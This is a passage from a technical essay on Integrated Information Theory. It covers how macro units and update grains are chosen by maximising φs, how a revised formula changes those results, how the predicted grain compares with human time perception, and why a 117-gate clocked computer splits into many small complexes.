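|---|---|---|
| both cells (not allowed) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.25 |
| neither | 0 | 0 |

The cells physically influence each other equally, but under the rule at least one direction of influence always disappears. The φs of A and B as a system of two units is therefore 0, since a system must be able to act on itself in both directions. Separate relays would solve the problem, one carrying signals from A to B and belonging to A, the other carrying signals back and belonging to B. The single relay could also join the system, as a third unit or as a constituent of one of the other two, but it cannot connect the cells while remaining outside the system. This restriction matters for hardware because designers of digital machines often save wiring by letting many parts take turns on one channel.

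Under this rule, the calculation uses different noise for each macro unit, so the resulting macro TPM does not describe any run that the machine could go through. It shows no effect of B on A where an experimenter would measure one. Marshall and colleagues accept such differences from other methods for finding macro levels, many of which are designed for prediction or compression, because they hold that IIT is meant to describe what a system is for itself. That defense works only for someone who already accepts that causal power must not be counted twice.

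The noise also affects whether longer updates can make up for very short micro steps. The two gates that copy each other with probability 0.01 per step, and otherwise keep their own values, influence each other strongly over 100 steps. Changing B's starting value from 0 to 1 raises the probability that A ends at 1 by 0.43. If we treat each gate as a macro unit with a τ of 100 whose state is its latest value, this effect falls to about 0.004. The calculation of A's next state replaces B with noise after the first micro update, so B's starting value has only a 1% chance of reaching A, and A may later lose it. No other mapping could raise the effect above 0.01.

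As the equations stand, a longer update does not recover a slow, steady interaction between two units if that interaction requires one of them to hold its value throughout. It can recover an interaction that travels through relays, because each relay can belong to the unit that feeds it and carry the signal onward. How a delay is modeled can therefore determine whether two gates count as interacting at the coarser grain.

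## Comparing grains to find the maximum

The search for units produces candidate systems made of micro units, macro units or both. Each candidate has its own TPM, and the same formula gives φs for all of them. Once Marshall and colleagues have derived a macro TPM, they make no further reference to the grain of its units or to what the units contain. All φs values are in bits, so they are directly comparable, and the highest value among overlapping candidates determines the grain.

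A coarse description can have a higher φs than the fine description behind it, even though it leaves out detail. φs is high when a system's present state makes one particular cause and one particular effect probable, and when cutting the system would make them much less probable. Merging noisy or redundant states can therefore raise φs.

### A pair that scores higher as one unit

The smallest example is the pair of noisy AND gates that passed the admissibility test. If both units are on, each stays on with probability 0.95. Otherwise each is on at the next update with probability 0.05, or 0.06 if it is off and its neighbor is on. Both are currently off, so each unit's neighbor has little effect on its next state, and the pair has a φs of only 0.005.

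Marshall and colleagues try all 14 mappings over one update. The best one makes the macro unit on only when both micro units are on, which gives this table:

| Macro unit now | Probability of off next | Probability of on next |
|---|---|---|
| off | 0.997 | 0.003 |
| on | 0.0975 | 0.9025 |

If both macro states were equally likely now, the unit would be off next with probability 0.547. Being off now raises this to 0.997, so the effect value is 0.997 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547), or 0.863. On the cause side, a unit that is off now was off one update earlier with probability 0.911, which gives 0.911 × log₂(0.997 / 0.547), or 0.788. The φs is the smaller of the two values, so it is 0.788 for the macro unit, compared with 0.005 for the micro pair.

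Part of this gain arises because the connections between the two gates now lie inside one unit, where no partition can cut them. Without any partition, the micro pair would score 0.14. The rest comes from merging three states with nearly the same consequences and from changing the mix of interventions. "Both on" makes up a quarter of the interventions at the micro level and half at the macro level.

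Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, found that an earlier measure, effective information, could also peak at a coarser grain. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected to how the macro states were weighted. He argued in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that each macro state's probability should be the sum of the probabilities of its micro states. Hoel (2021), in *A primer on causal emergence*, replied that the criticism misunderstood the theory.

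Aaronson criticized effective information, but φs also gives macro states equal weight. If the AND pair's macro unit were off in three quarters of the interventions and on in one quarter, as his rule requires, the same formulas would give it a φs of about 0.36. The macro unit would still have the highest φs by a wide margin, but if the values were closer, the choice of weights could determine which grain has the maximum.

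### Grouping units, updates or both

In the AND pair, all of the gain comes from grouping units, because the macro unit spans a single update. The same is true of the second example, a square of four units that are all off. Each unit turns on with probability 0.05, plus 0.01 if it is already on, 0.1 if its horizontal neighbor is on, and 0.8 if both units in the other row are on. The best micro systems are the two rows, at 0.044 each.

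Marshall and colleagues make each row a macro unit that is on when both of its units are on. The probability that one row is on at the next update is at least 0.79 if the other row is on now, and at most 0.026 if the other row is off. The rows therefore roughly copy each other, and together they have a φs of 1.004.

The third example groups both units and updates. Its eight units, all on, form two mirror-image halves, A to D and E to H. A and B each roughly copy G, which is in the other half, and C is usually on if A or B was on. D responds to A, B and C and weakly influences A and B. The other half works the same way, with E and F copying C.

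Each half forms a macro unit whose state depends only on its output, C or G, over two updates. A signal from G needs one update to reach A and B and another to reach C. If the macro units had the same outputs but spanned only one update, neither half would affect the other. Over two updates, the halves act like two units that copy each other, with a φs of 1.118.

| Example | What is grouped | Highest micro φs | Macro φs |
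|---|---|---|---|
| Two units | units | 0.005 | 0.788 |
| Four units | units | 0.044 | 1.004 |
| Eight units | units and updates | 0.135 | 1.118 |

None of the three examples groups only updates. *Can the macro beat the micro?* (Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that does, using the previous version of the theory, IIT 3.0. In an early version of the analysis, two units had a Φ of 0.07 over one update. Over two updates, Φ fell to 0.01 when every history was listed separately, but rose to 0.12 when each unit counted as off only if it had been off at both updates.

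This result does not carry over directly to the current framework. The table for two updates had a row for every two-step history, whereas a micro TPM must now predict the next state from the present state alone. One of the spatial examples in that early analysis would also fail under the current rules. It resembled the square of four units, and grouping its rows raised Φ from 0.11 to 0.6, but the two units in a row did not affect each other, so they could not form a macro unit.

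### How a longer update can lose

For a single unit, noise accumulates from one update to the next. A gate that keeps its value with probability 0.9 at each update has the same value two updates later with probability 0.82. If the macro unit's state is the gate's latest value, φs falls from 0.76 over one update to 0.59 over two. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the φs of a single micro unit can never peak at a macro grain.

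A poor mapping can erase a regularity. A gate that flips at every update has a φs of 1 under the 2023 formula. Suppose a macro unit counts as on if the gate is on at least once in two updates. The gate will be on once in the next two updates whatever its present value, so the macro unit's state makes no difference to what follows and its φs is 0.

Coarse systems also have fewer states. A single macro unit has only two, which limits its φs to one bit under the 2023 formula. The two gates that swap values have a φs of 2 bits, so no single macro unit built from them can match that under any mapping.

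This limit also affects the noisy AND pair, which Marshall and colleagues analyze only with both gates off. When both are on, each depends heavily on the other, since turning one off would lower the other's chance of staying on from 0.95 to 0.06 or less. The micro formula then gives the pair a φs of 1.67, more than any single macro unit could have. The same two gates, with the same TPM, exist as one macro unit when they are off and as two micro units when they are on. In IIT, a system's definite grain depends on its state and can change without any change in the wiring.

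### The need for alternatives

All these results use the 2023 formula, under which more reliable units generally score higher. The revision by Mayner and colleagues changes this by capping φs at −log₂ p, where p is again the probability of the specified effect. They call this cap intrinsic differentiation, and it measures the range of alternatives that a system gives itself. They now call the familiar part of the calculation intrinsic specification. It is p · log₂(p / p̄), where p̄ is the average probability of the same effect over all interventions. The revised φs is the smallest of the old φs, intrinsic differentiation and intrinsic specification, taken over both the cause and effect sides.

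Intrinsic differentiation is 0 for a perfectly reliable gate and specification is 0 for a perfectly random one, so φs is highest in between. For a gate that keeps its value with probability p, the maximum φs is 0.427, at p = 0.744.

The revision also changes the effect of longer updates. The following table gives the φs of the gate that keeps its value with probability 0.9 per update, again with its latest value as the macro state.

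| Updates (τ) | Probability of the same value | φs, 2023 formula | φs, revised formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.763 | 0.152 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.585 | 0.286 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.451 | 0.404 |
| 4 | 0.705 | 0.349 | 0.349 |

The gate's integrated information peaks at a grain of one update under the 2023 formula, but at three updates under the revised formula, because the gate is too predictable over a shorter period. The claim that a single unit can never peak at a macro grain therefore no longer holds. Mayner and colleagues do not discuss this consequence.

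The effect is extreme for reliable hardware. If an isolated memory cell flips by mistake once in 10¹⁵ updates and each update takes 10 picoseconds, the cell reaches p = 0.744 after about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ updates, so its grain under this mapping would be about an hour.

Mayner and colleagues repeat the AND-pair example with different amounts of noise. Each gate turns on with probability p when both gates are off, and stays on with probability 1 − p when both are on. The macro unit scores higher than the micro pair only for p between 0.096 and 0.5. The original example used p = 0.05, which is outside this range, so its result reverses under the revised measure.

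At p = 0.05, the macro unit is so likely to stay off that its intrinsic differentiation is only −log₂ 0.997, or 0.004. Its φs therefore falls from 0.788 to 0.004, just below the pair's 0.005. Applying the published formulas to the published probabilities puts the crossover nearer 0.06 than 0.096, but p = 0.05 is below both values, so the pair has the higher φs either way.

The square of four units has the same problem. Its two macro units both stay off with probability 0.986, which caps their φs at 0.020, while a micro row has 0.044. Another mapping might still give the macro level the higher φs. But under the formula in *Intrinsic cause-effect power*, at least two of the three macro systems in *Intrinsic units* do not have a higher φs than their micro rivals, even though the two papers share two authors and appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2026.

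Larger systems can combine many alternatives with a specific effect. Suppose a ten-unit system repeats its present state with probability p and otherwise moves to any other state with equal probability. The two effect-side quantities both equal two bits when p = 1/4. In a six-unit system with adjustable noise, Mayner and colleagues find that all six units form the complex over a wide range of noise levels. The complex breaks into pairs when the noise is high, but the new requirement does not cause this.

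### Perfectly reliable units

For deterministic units, p is 1, so the cap makes the revised φs 0, however many units there are and however they are wired. The cause may still be uncertain, since a two-input AND gate at 0 could have had any of three input combinations, but this uncertainty cannot raise the minimum.

The ring of identical gates described earlier is fully deterministic, yet the 2023 formula gives it an extremely large Φ. Under the revision, its φs drops to 0, so the ring no longer qualifies as a complex at the micro grain.

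A macro unit can be unpredictable even when its parts are not. Suppose three perfectly reliable gates each take the majority value of all three, and a macro unit is on whenever gate A is on. If A is on, it stays on unless both other gates are off. The macro table averages over the other gates' states, so the unit keeps its state with probability 3/4. Its revised φs would be 0.415, close to the maximum for a single unit.

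But the admissibility test rules this unit out, because its three gates together have a φs of 0.

Mayner and colleagues list other sources of alternatives at the macro level, including background conditions that fluctuate during a long update. They argue that macro systems often have more intrinsic differentiation than their parts, even when the parts are nearly deterministic. The parts still need some indeterminism of their own to qualify as constituents. In the AND pair, however, the macro unit has much less intrinsic differentiation than its parts (0.004 bits against 0.148 on the effect side), because the mapping merges three states into one that almost never changes.

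### The size of the search

Finding the true maximum requires computing φs for every candidate set of units, under every partition and every admissible mapping. The eight-unit example has 255 possible sets at the micro level. A partition divides a set into parts and cuts each part's inputs, outputs or both. There are about 680,000 ways to divide and cut eight units, although some produce the same cut.

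Marshall and colleagues could check all the micro systems in this example, but here and in the square of four units they tested only one mapping per macro unit. Their values of 1.118 and 1.004 are therefore lower bounds for the macro level. Some coarser system scores higher than the micro systems under the 2023 formula, but these tests don't locate the maximum.

For real hardware, even the TPM is too large to list in full. IIT researchers have analyzed a 117-unit computer, which is tiny by engineering standards but has about 1.7 × 10³⁵ states. Listing its table at a billion rows per second would take about five quintillion years. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that in practice nobody can identify complexes from full knowledge of the micro TPM. They suggest using the theory's principles to find likely candidates, "at the expense of many assumptions and approximations."

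Nobody has carried out the full search on a real chip or brain. *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings* (Leung and Tsuchiya, 2022) compared timescales in recordings from fly brains. Normalized Φ peaked at a timescale of about 5 milliseconds, but raw Φ did not peak there. Recordings cannot replace the interventions that a TPM requires.

A program might be able to search larger systems by keeping only the best system at each level of coarseness and building on it. In the early version of the 2016 analysis, that system nearly always lay on a path to the best system overall. But the eight-unit example shows how this shortcut could fail. Its best micro system consists of A, C, E and G, two units from each half, with a φs of 0.135. The halves that form the successful macro units have a φs of only 0.030 each, so the program would discard them at the start.

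### Ties and small changes

IIT's definition requires a complex to have strictly higher φs than any system that overlaps it, with no tie-breaker, so if two overlapping systems tie for the highest φs, neither is a complex.

Ties are likely in regular circuits. In the eight-unit example, B plays the same role as A, so replacing A with B in the best micro system leaves φs at 0.135. If no macro system scored higher, these overlapping micro systems would rule each other out. Swapping the labels "on" and "off" in a mapping also produces a tie, because it never changes φs, but this kind is presumably harmless, since Marshall and colleagues regard the two states of a micro unit as mere complements.

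Exact ties should be rare in circuits whose parts all differ slightly, but near-ties matter too. Under the revised formula, the gate that keeps its value with probability 0.9 has a grain of three updates. The values below show what happens when the gate is slightly more reliable.

| Probability of keeping the value per update | φs over three updates | φs over four updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.906 | 0.381 | 0.374 |
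| 0.908 | 0.374 | 0.382 |

The highest φs barely changes, but the grain jumps from three updates to four. A small change in temperature or supply voltage could have this effect on a physical gate. In the AND pair, crossing the threshold changes the number of units from two to one.

IIT does not make these jumps gradual, because the system with the highest φs exists for itself, however small its lead, and the runner-up contributes nothing to the experience. Marshall and colleagues describe a fixed TPM as a convenient assumption and expect the real one to change at every update. A system near a crossover could then switch grains repeatedly. Their framework does not describe what the system would experience when its grain changes.

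## Checking the predicted grain against human experience

People can report what they perceive, so they are the only systems whose predicted grain we can compare with their experience. If IIT is right, the grain with the highest φs in the human cortex should match the shortest instant a person can experience as separate from the next. Comolatti and colleagues list this among their predictions. For neurons, they expect the grain to depend on how fast synapses and cells respond.

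### From 100 milliseconds to 30

The proposed length of an experience has changed over the years. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, described a neuron "firing strongly for 100 msec" and suggested that each experience lasts about that long. The 100 milliseconds was an illustration, but they ruled out additional experiences in the same brain lasting a microsecond or an hour.

IIT researchers now usually cite a grain of about 30 milliseconds. Comolatti and colleagues assume it for single neurons, while Marshall and colleagues suggest it for minicolumns, narrow columns of neurons that run through the layers of the cortex. These are very different candidates for a unit, and IIT gives no reason to expect them to share a grain. Longer updates can have higher φs than shorter ones, so a grain of tens of milliseconds is possible for either. Both groups point out that 30 milliseconds fits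 the results of perception experiments, but neither calculated it from a model of the cortex, so the fit can't count as evidence for the theory.

### What perception experiments measure

Psychologists estimate the shortest instant of experience from several thresholds. The fusion threshold is the point at which a flickering light starts to look steady. The simultaneity threshold is the gap below which two stimuli seem to occur together, and the order threshold is the gap below which people cannot tell which came first. Comolatti and colleagues cite studies and reviews published up to 2018 that give a range of 10 to 60 milliseconds, depending on the method. This range includes the proposed grain of 30 milliseconds and excludes the older figure of 100 milliseconds, but it is wide enough that a grain of 15 or 50 milliseconds would also have fit.

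These thresholds measure different things. Someone may notice that two clicks were not simultaneous without knowing which came first. Some thresholds may also arise before a signal reaches the cortex, for instance if the eye blurs a rapid flicker.

The brain also uses time differences that nobody experiences as such. Comolatti and colleagues mention brainstem neurons that detect gaps of microseconds between a sound's arrival at each ear. The listener hears where the sound comes from, not that it reached one ear first. An experiment that only measures how well people use timing information could therefore find a much finer limit than the grain of their experience.

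Even a perfectly measured threshold would not translate directly into an update grain. Suppose the brain divided time into fixed windows of 30 milliseconds, and two clicks seemed simultaneous whenever they fell into the same window. Clicks 15 milliseconds apart would fall into different windows half the time. An experimenter who defined the threshold as the gap that people notice on half the trials would therefore report 15 milliseconds, half the actual grain. Sliding windows have no fixed boundaries, so the rule that the threshold is half the grain does not apply to them.

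### Why nobody has tested the prediction

A test needs two independent numbers, the threshold measured in perception and the grain calculated from φs. So far only the threshold is available, because nobody has the transition probability matrix (TPM) of a human cortex, which is needed to calculate the grain. The recordings from fly brains cannot substitute for it, and flies cannot report what they experience.

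Researchers could look for indirect evidence using drugs that slow synapses and cells. If the grain depends on the speed of synapses and cells, such a drug should lengthen the shortest instant. But many other theories would also predict that a slower brain has coarser perception, so a positive result would not favor IIT in particular.

Marshall and colleagues hold that experience changes only when the complex's units change state, which allows a more distinctive test. If an experimenter shifted the timing of some spikes, or the firing rate, without changing any unit's state, the person should notice nothing, even if the shift clearly affected the rest of the brain. Researchers would have to commit to a mapping from spikes to macro states before the experiment. Otherwise, they could dismiss any change the person noticed by concluding that the mapping was wrong.

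### How a short update can hold a long present

Comolatti and colleagues attribute the whole felt present to a single state. To show how one short update could support the experience of several notes together, they use a model of seven units in a row, A to G, which they assume is part of a larger complex. Each unit's state covers about 30 milliseconds. A delay line outside the complex carries a record of recent sounds past the row, from G toward A.

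Suppose a listener hears two 30-millisecond tones separated by 60 milliseconds of silence. Just after the second tone, G is on because of that tone, E and F are off because of the silence, and D is on because of the first tone. A, B and C are off because it was quiet before. A single state of the row therefore holds a trace of the last 210 milliseconds.

A trace alone is not an experience of time, because its direction depends on an outside observer knowing which end of the row is later. Comolatti and colleagues argue that the direction must come from the row's own causal structure. In their model, each unit connects to its neighbor on the "then" side (toward A) with strength 0.6, to itself with 0.3, and to its neighbor on the "now" side (toward G) with 0.1. As a result, causes lie toward the now and effects toward the then. For example, units C, D, E and F together have their cause in D,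 E and F, and their effect in C, D and E. The researchers identify this asymmetry with the way each moment seems to slip away from the now.

The groups of units also nest and overlap. CDEF and BCDE share CDE and together make up BCDEF. In the same way, a short moment lies within longer ones, and overlapping moments join into a continuous present. Of the row's 127 possible groups, 79 specify distinctions. The analysis concentrates on groups of adjacent units, which account for nearly a third of the 79.

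Grasso, Hendren and Tononi (2026), in *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure*, contrast this with the experience of space. In a grid whose connections have no preferred direction, a group of units can have its cause and its effect over the same units. They identify such groups with regions of space, which feel as if they stay in place. They also specify that "an experience" in IIT means the shortest snapshot, which may contain a feeling of succession without being made up of successive feelings.

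In this model the length of the felt present depends on the number of units in the row. At 30 milliseconds per unit, a three-second present would need about 100 units, and the 12 seconds that the psychologist William James thought possible would need 400.

The match with clock time is flexible. If the delay line moved the sounds along half as fast, the same state of the row would stand for 420 milliseconds of sound but feel no different. Signals from higher brain areas could also change units near the "then" end, so a later sound could alter how someone hears an earlier one, as happens in some perceptual illusions. Comolatti and colleagues predict that artificially activating a unit near that end would make a stimulus seem to have occurred earlier. Nobody yet knows where in the brain to look for such rows, although the researchers suggest areas that process sound, speech and music.

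The model is not evidence that the update lasts 30 milliseconds, because its units have that grain by assumption. It does imply, however, that time can be felt without any change of state. Tononi wrote in 2015 that a complex can specify its structure even at a fixed point, where its state no longer changes. A row of this kind that stayed in the same state for an hour would therefore support an experience of flowing time throughout.

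### Objections from the study of felt time

Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan argued in *In search of lost time* (2022), before this account appeared, that IIT neglects the continuity, flow and extent of experience. They quote a 2015 footnote in which Tononi and Koch described the "seemingly continuous" stream of consciousness as a series of separate snapshots, each with its own window of time. IIT holds that an experience is identical to a causal structure, so Singhal and colleagues object that if the stream only seems continuous, experience has a feature that the structure lacks.

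The later account partly addresses this by having the windows overlap, with a new causal structure at every micro update. If a micro update lasts a picosecond, as Comolatti and colleagues suppose for illustration, 30 billion windows begin within 30 milliseconds, and most of the experiences are identical or nearly so. This removes the sharp breaks between windows, but causal relations still hold only within a single state, so nothing in the theory connects one experience to the next. A defender of IIT could reply that nobody ever experiences more than one present, so there is no further continuity to explain. That reply fails if people are directly aware of one present passing into another, but introspection may not be reliable enough to establish whether they are.

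Singhal and colleagues also doubt that a single timescale can cover everything a person hears. Locating a sound involves differences of a millisecond or two, while the intonation of a sentence unfolds over seconds. In one of their examples, a melody repeats the same five notes in three bars, and the notes sound different in the third bar because of the two bars before it. In another, bursts of noise separate three beats. A series of snapshots would alternate between beat and noise, but a listener hears the beats as a sequence.

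The flow account handles these cases better than the earlier theory did. The grain limits only the shortest moment, and longer moments exist in the same state, so three beats can belong to one experience without anything connecting separate snapshots. But the row must be long enough to hold all three beats, and the model has only seven units. Comolatti and colleagues attribute the grouping of sounds into words and phrases to connections between brain areas that they have not yet modeled.

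In *Time consciousness*, Kent and Wittmann also describe the present as containing many points in time that a person experiences together. But they think the brain builds this present by integrating short unconscious moments, whereas IIT locates all of it in one short macro state.

The critics also want a separate axiom for time. Singhal and colleagues propose that every experience is extended, is continuous and has an asymmetric direction. They credit an earlier proposal to Hunt, who argued in 2016 that people know the passage of time as certainly as anything else. His corresponding postulate was that time also passes in the external world and that experience maps onto this passage.

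IIT's proponents reject an axiom that every experience feels extended and directed in time, because some experiences appear to be timeless. Comolatti and colleagues cite reports from deep meditation and psychedelic drugs. Singhal and colleagues answer that people often describe the same states as having no content or composition, so taking the reports literally would undermine IIT's existing axioms too. IIT's account of temporal flow does not settle this disagreement, because it explains how an experience could feel extended and directed, but not whether every experience must, as the critics claim.

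### Updates instead of seconds

In 2014 Tononi and Koch still stated, as part of the exclusion axiom, that experience flows "at a particular speed". The current definitions include no speed, because they measure the update grain in micro updates and the TPM does not record how long each one takes. Two systems with the same TPM, in the same state and with the same recent history, therefore have the same φs at every grain, even if one runs a thousand times faster. This follows from the definitions in *Intrinsic units* and its claim that a physical system is its TPM, though Marshall and colleagues do not state it there.

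The following table assumes that a micro update in the brain lasts one millisecond and that the grain is 30 updates. It compares the seven-unit row with two hypothetical copies that have the same TPM and whose delay lines have changed speed to match.

| System | Micro update | Update grain | Clock time covered by the felt present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 millisecond | 30 milliseconds | 210 milliseconds |
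| 1,000 times slower | 1 second | 30 seconds | 3.5 minutes |
| 1,000 times faster | 1 microsecond | 30 microseconds | 210 microseconds |

According to IIT, the present would feel equally long in all three, because the causal structure would be the same. The slow copy would perceive the world differently, since two clicks a second apart would usually seem simultaneous to it. Under IIT, then, running much faster or slower than a brain, as some analog chips do, does not make a machine less of a candidate for consciousness. A theory with Hunt's axiom might imply otherwise, because it would tie experience to time passing outside the system.

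The equivalence holds only if everything in the system changes speed by the same factor. Halving a processor's clock rate leaves its cycle-by-cycle TPM unchanged, but the gates still switch as fast as before, so each clock cycle contains twice as many gate delays. This changes the gate-level TPM, which has to include the clock.

For the same reason, we can infer little about a machine's grain from a threshold in milliseconds. Thirty milliseconds is 30 updates if the brain's micro update lasts a millisecond, but 30 billion if it lasts a picosecond, and nobody knows which is closer. Even if experiments confirmed a 30-millisecond grain in the cortex, engineers could not convert it into a number of gate delays or clock cycles. They would have to find a chip's grain from its own TPM.

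## Finding the complexes of a clocked computer

If a chip's grain has to come from its own TPM, finding that grain requires working out which sets of the chip's parts form complexes. In a 2014 preprint, Tononi and Koch considered a computer that simulates a human brain down to the biophysics of its synapses. They proposed analyzing the computer's physical parts, such as transistors, to find the grain with the most integrated information. They suspected that the computer would divide into many tiny complexes "at the very fast temporal scale of the computer clock."

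Tononi and Koch's reason was the small fan-in and fan-out of digital circuits. Each gate receives signals from only a few others and sends signals to only a few, whereas a cortical neuron typically has thousands of inputs. In the preprint, they use this to explain why the complexes would be small. In the version published in 2015, they also use it to explain why cause-effect power would peak at the clock's timescale.

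However, a system with few connections can still form a large complex. Each gate in the ring of identical gates described earlier has only three inputs, including one from itself, yet the whole ring is a complex with an extremely large Φ under the 2023 formula. The conjecture's timescale is also imprecise, because a gate can switch many times within one clock cycle. If the tiny complexes consist of single gates or transistors, their grain could be far finer than the clock's.

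*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) repeats the expectation that a computer would break into many parts, whatever software it runs. It adds that a silicon brain with a causal structure much like that of a natural brain would be conscious, so the objection is to how computers are organized, not to silicon.

### A four-gate target and a 117-gate computer

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested the idea on a computer small enough to analyze. The computer has 117 gates and simulates a target system of four gates, P, Q, R and S. It is a basic stored-program machine, so its program sits in memory, and a new program makes it simulate something else. Four of the seven researchers, including Marshall and Findlay, later described the computer's parts in a research proposal, *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness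 through Integrated Information Theory*.

Four data registers, P′, Q′, R′ and S′, hold the simulated state. The program and instruction registers hold the target's TPM. A multiplexer, a circuit that selects among several inputs, combines the state with the TPM to find the next state. Buffers store the result until the clock lets the data registers change. Frequency dividers derive slower timing signals from the fast clock signal.

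The TPM of four deterministic gates has 16 rows, one for each state, and each row gives four next values. Suppose the target is in state 1010 and the row for that state gives 0110. The computer then goes through these stages:

| Stage | Data registers | Buffers |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated step begins | 1010 | result of an earlier step |
| The multiplexer has found the next state | 1010 | 0110 |
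| The clock has let the registers change | 0110 | 0110 |

The computer takes eight updates to make the transition that the target makes in one. The buffers and the clock prevent mistakes during those eight updates. If P′ took its new value before the multiplexer had finished with the other three, the multiplexer would look up the row for 0010 instead of 1010, and the simulation would go wrong.

The computer is functionally equivalent to the target in the sense that reading the computer's data registers once every eight updates gives exactly the target's sequence of states. But this reading leaves out the other 113 gates, and IIT requires analyzing all 117.

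The TPM of 117 gates is far too large to list. According to Marshall and colleagues, the machine's bottlenecks allow shortcuts that make the analysis feasible. One shortcut follows from IIT itself, in which a candidate set has a φs of 0 if some part of it receives nothing from the rest or sends nothing to the rest. The search can therefore skip every set in which some gate cannot reach another along wires inside the set.

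### Twenty-four small complexes

The four gates of the target form a single complex, with a high Φ for its size. The computer as a whole has a φs of 0 and splits into 24 complexes, each with a Φ of at most 6. For comparison, the two gates that swap values have a Φ of 4 by themselves. Even if each of the 117 gates belonged to a complex, the complexes would average fewer than five gates.

*Only what exists can cause* (2022) lists memory registers and the clock among the parts with φs above 0, and calls the computer as a whole an aggregate of "dust". Marshall and colleagues report that the result holds across the computer's states.

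The researchers then gave the computer a new target, four gates called WXYZ that follow Rule 110. Under this rule, the next value of each cell in a row depends on its present value and those of its two neighbors. WXYZ has a very different cause-effect structure from PQRS, but the structures in the computer stay "simple and stereotyped", as Marshall and colleagues put it. *Only what exists can cause* makes the stronger claim that the computer's structures would be the same whatever it simulated.

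A new program changes only the state of the gates that store it, not the wiring or the TPM of the 117 gates. But a circuit's state can determine which of its connections work. In the three-gate circuit at the start, for example, A and B form a loop only when C is at 1. A different program could in principle have joined parts of the computer that the first program left separate, so the researchers had to check.

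Findlay and colleagues conclude from these results that two systems can do the same things without having the same experience, and that this holds whatever the simulated system does. They extend the conclusion to people, arguing that, according to IIT, a digital computer could simulate human behavior without having human experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain."

### The clock sends signals but receives none

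The clock alone makes the φs of the whole computer 0. Suppose the clock is a single gate K that flips at every update, and R is a register that changes only when K is 1. If K and R are the candidate system, one possible partition replaces any input from R to K with noise. K has no input from R, so this partition changes nothing and the φs of the pair is 0.

K alone has a φs of 1 under the 2023 formula, so it is a tiny complex. Adding more registers to the candidate system doesn't raise its φs above 0. If a clock drives a billion gates and receives nothing back, the system containing the clock and the gates still has a φs of 0.

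A frequency divider can split off in the same way. In a simple design, it is a gate that flips when its input is 1 and otherwise keeps its value. Three in a row, driven by K, produce a signal that repeats every eight updates instead of every two. Each divider affects the next but receives no input from it, so no two can belong to the same complex.

Tononi and Koch used the same reasoning for feed-forward networks, in which signals travel in one direction from layer to layer. Inputs from outside fully determine the first layer, and the last layer affects nothing in the network, so neither can belong to a complex. Once these two are excluded, the same argument applies to the layers next to them, and so on until none remain.

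In a real chip, some influence may run back to the clock, and the argument from one-way connections then no longer excludes it. Many processors, for example, slow their clocks when they get hot, and the heat comes from the gates that the clock drives. The clock would still have to raise the φs of the set it joined, and if the only connection back to it is weak, a partition that cuts that connection makes little difference to the set.

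Excluding the clock does not explain why the rest of the computer splits into small complexes. If engineers built an artificial brain as one highly integrated network and timed it with a clock that received no input from it, the network and clock together would have a φs of 0. The network without the clock could still be a large complex, with the clock as a background unit. The important result for the 117-gate machine is therefore its split into 24 small complexes, rather than the φs of 0 for the whole.

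Even as a background unit, the clock helps cause that split. Signals in the computer run in a loop from the data registers through the multiplexer to the buffers and back to the data registers. Most of the time, the clock blocks the last link, so each register keeps its value regardless of what the buffers contain. For the next update, the register is an isolated memory cell, which has a φs of 1 by itself under the 2023 formula.

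### A unit that spans the whole simulated step

These results concern the finest grain, at which one simulated step takes eight updates. IIT lets a unit's state cover many updates, so the length of the step is not an obstacle in itself. The obvious fix is to build four macro units, each with an update grain of 8. One would contain the register P′ and some of the gates that compute its next value, and the other three would be built the same way from Q′, R′ and S′ and their gates.

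If IIT allowed any grouping and simply recorded what happens over eight updates, these four macro units would have the same TPM as P, Q, R and S. They would also have the same φs and Φ, because the formulas do not depend on what a unit contains. According to IIT, the computer would then have the target's experience. The conclusion that this machine is not conscious therefore depends on IIT's rules for macro units.

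Marshall and colleagues give two reasons why the repair fails: the computer's own units do not correspond to the functions it performs, and its bottlenecks rule out a complex with high Φ. They refer to *Intrinsic units* for the details.

The first problem comes from the admissibility test, which requires a unit's constituents to be integrated with one another. While the clock is blocking register P′, the gates of the multiplexer don't affect it, so a group made up of P′ and a few of those gates has a φs of 0 and fails, though P′ alone passes. Only memory cells and other small loops qualify as units at such a moment, but the function of the simulated gate P is spread over the register, the program, the multiplexer and a buffer.

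The second problem is that all four simulated gates need the multiplexer, but if it stays in the background, the ban on shared background units lets it carry signals for only one macro unit. If that unit is P's, noise replaces the multiplexer's inputs from the other three registers. Q, R and S can then no longer affect the other units through it, and a system in which some units affect no others has a φs of 0.

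Making the multiplexer a constituent of P's macro unit does not help much. The calculation of Q's next state replaces the constituents of P's unit with noise after the first update, so whatever the multiplexer computes later in the step cannot reach Q.

The multiplexer could also become a fifth unit. But a macro unit has only two states, so it could pass on at most one bit at a time, while the simulated state has four bits. Splitting the multiplexer into several units would solve this, but the resulting system would have more units than PQRS and different connections among them. Even if that system were a complex, its cause-effect structure would not be that of PQRS.

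This argument relies on the rules because nobody could try every grouping. A macro unit made of all 117 gates over eight updates would have 2⁹³⁶ possible histories, and each mapping assigns 0 or 1 to every history.

### The window and the clock's phase

A data register in the 117-gate machine can change only once every eight updates, but a macro unit's window slides forward at every update. A window of eight updates therefore usually contains parts of two simulated steps. A mapping that uses only the register's latest value avoids mixing the two steps.

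A second difficulty remains even then, and a circuit without a multiplexer isolates it. Registers A and B are connected directly to each other and swap values when a clock signal arrives, once every eight updates. At all other updates, each register keeps its own value. This is a clocked version of the two gates that swap at every step.

The following table applies the 2023 formula and the rules of *Intrinsic units* to this circuit. The last two columns treat each register as a macro unit with an update grain of 8.

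| At the next update | φs of one register alone | φs of the pair over one update | Does each register qualify as a macro unit? | Can A's present value affect B's next macro state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their values (seven times in eight) | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| They swap (once in eight) | 0 | 2 | no | yes |

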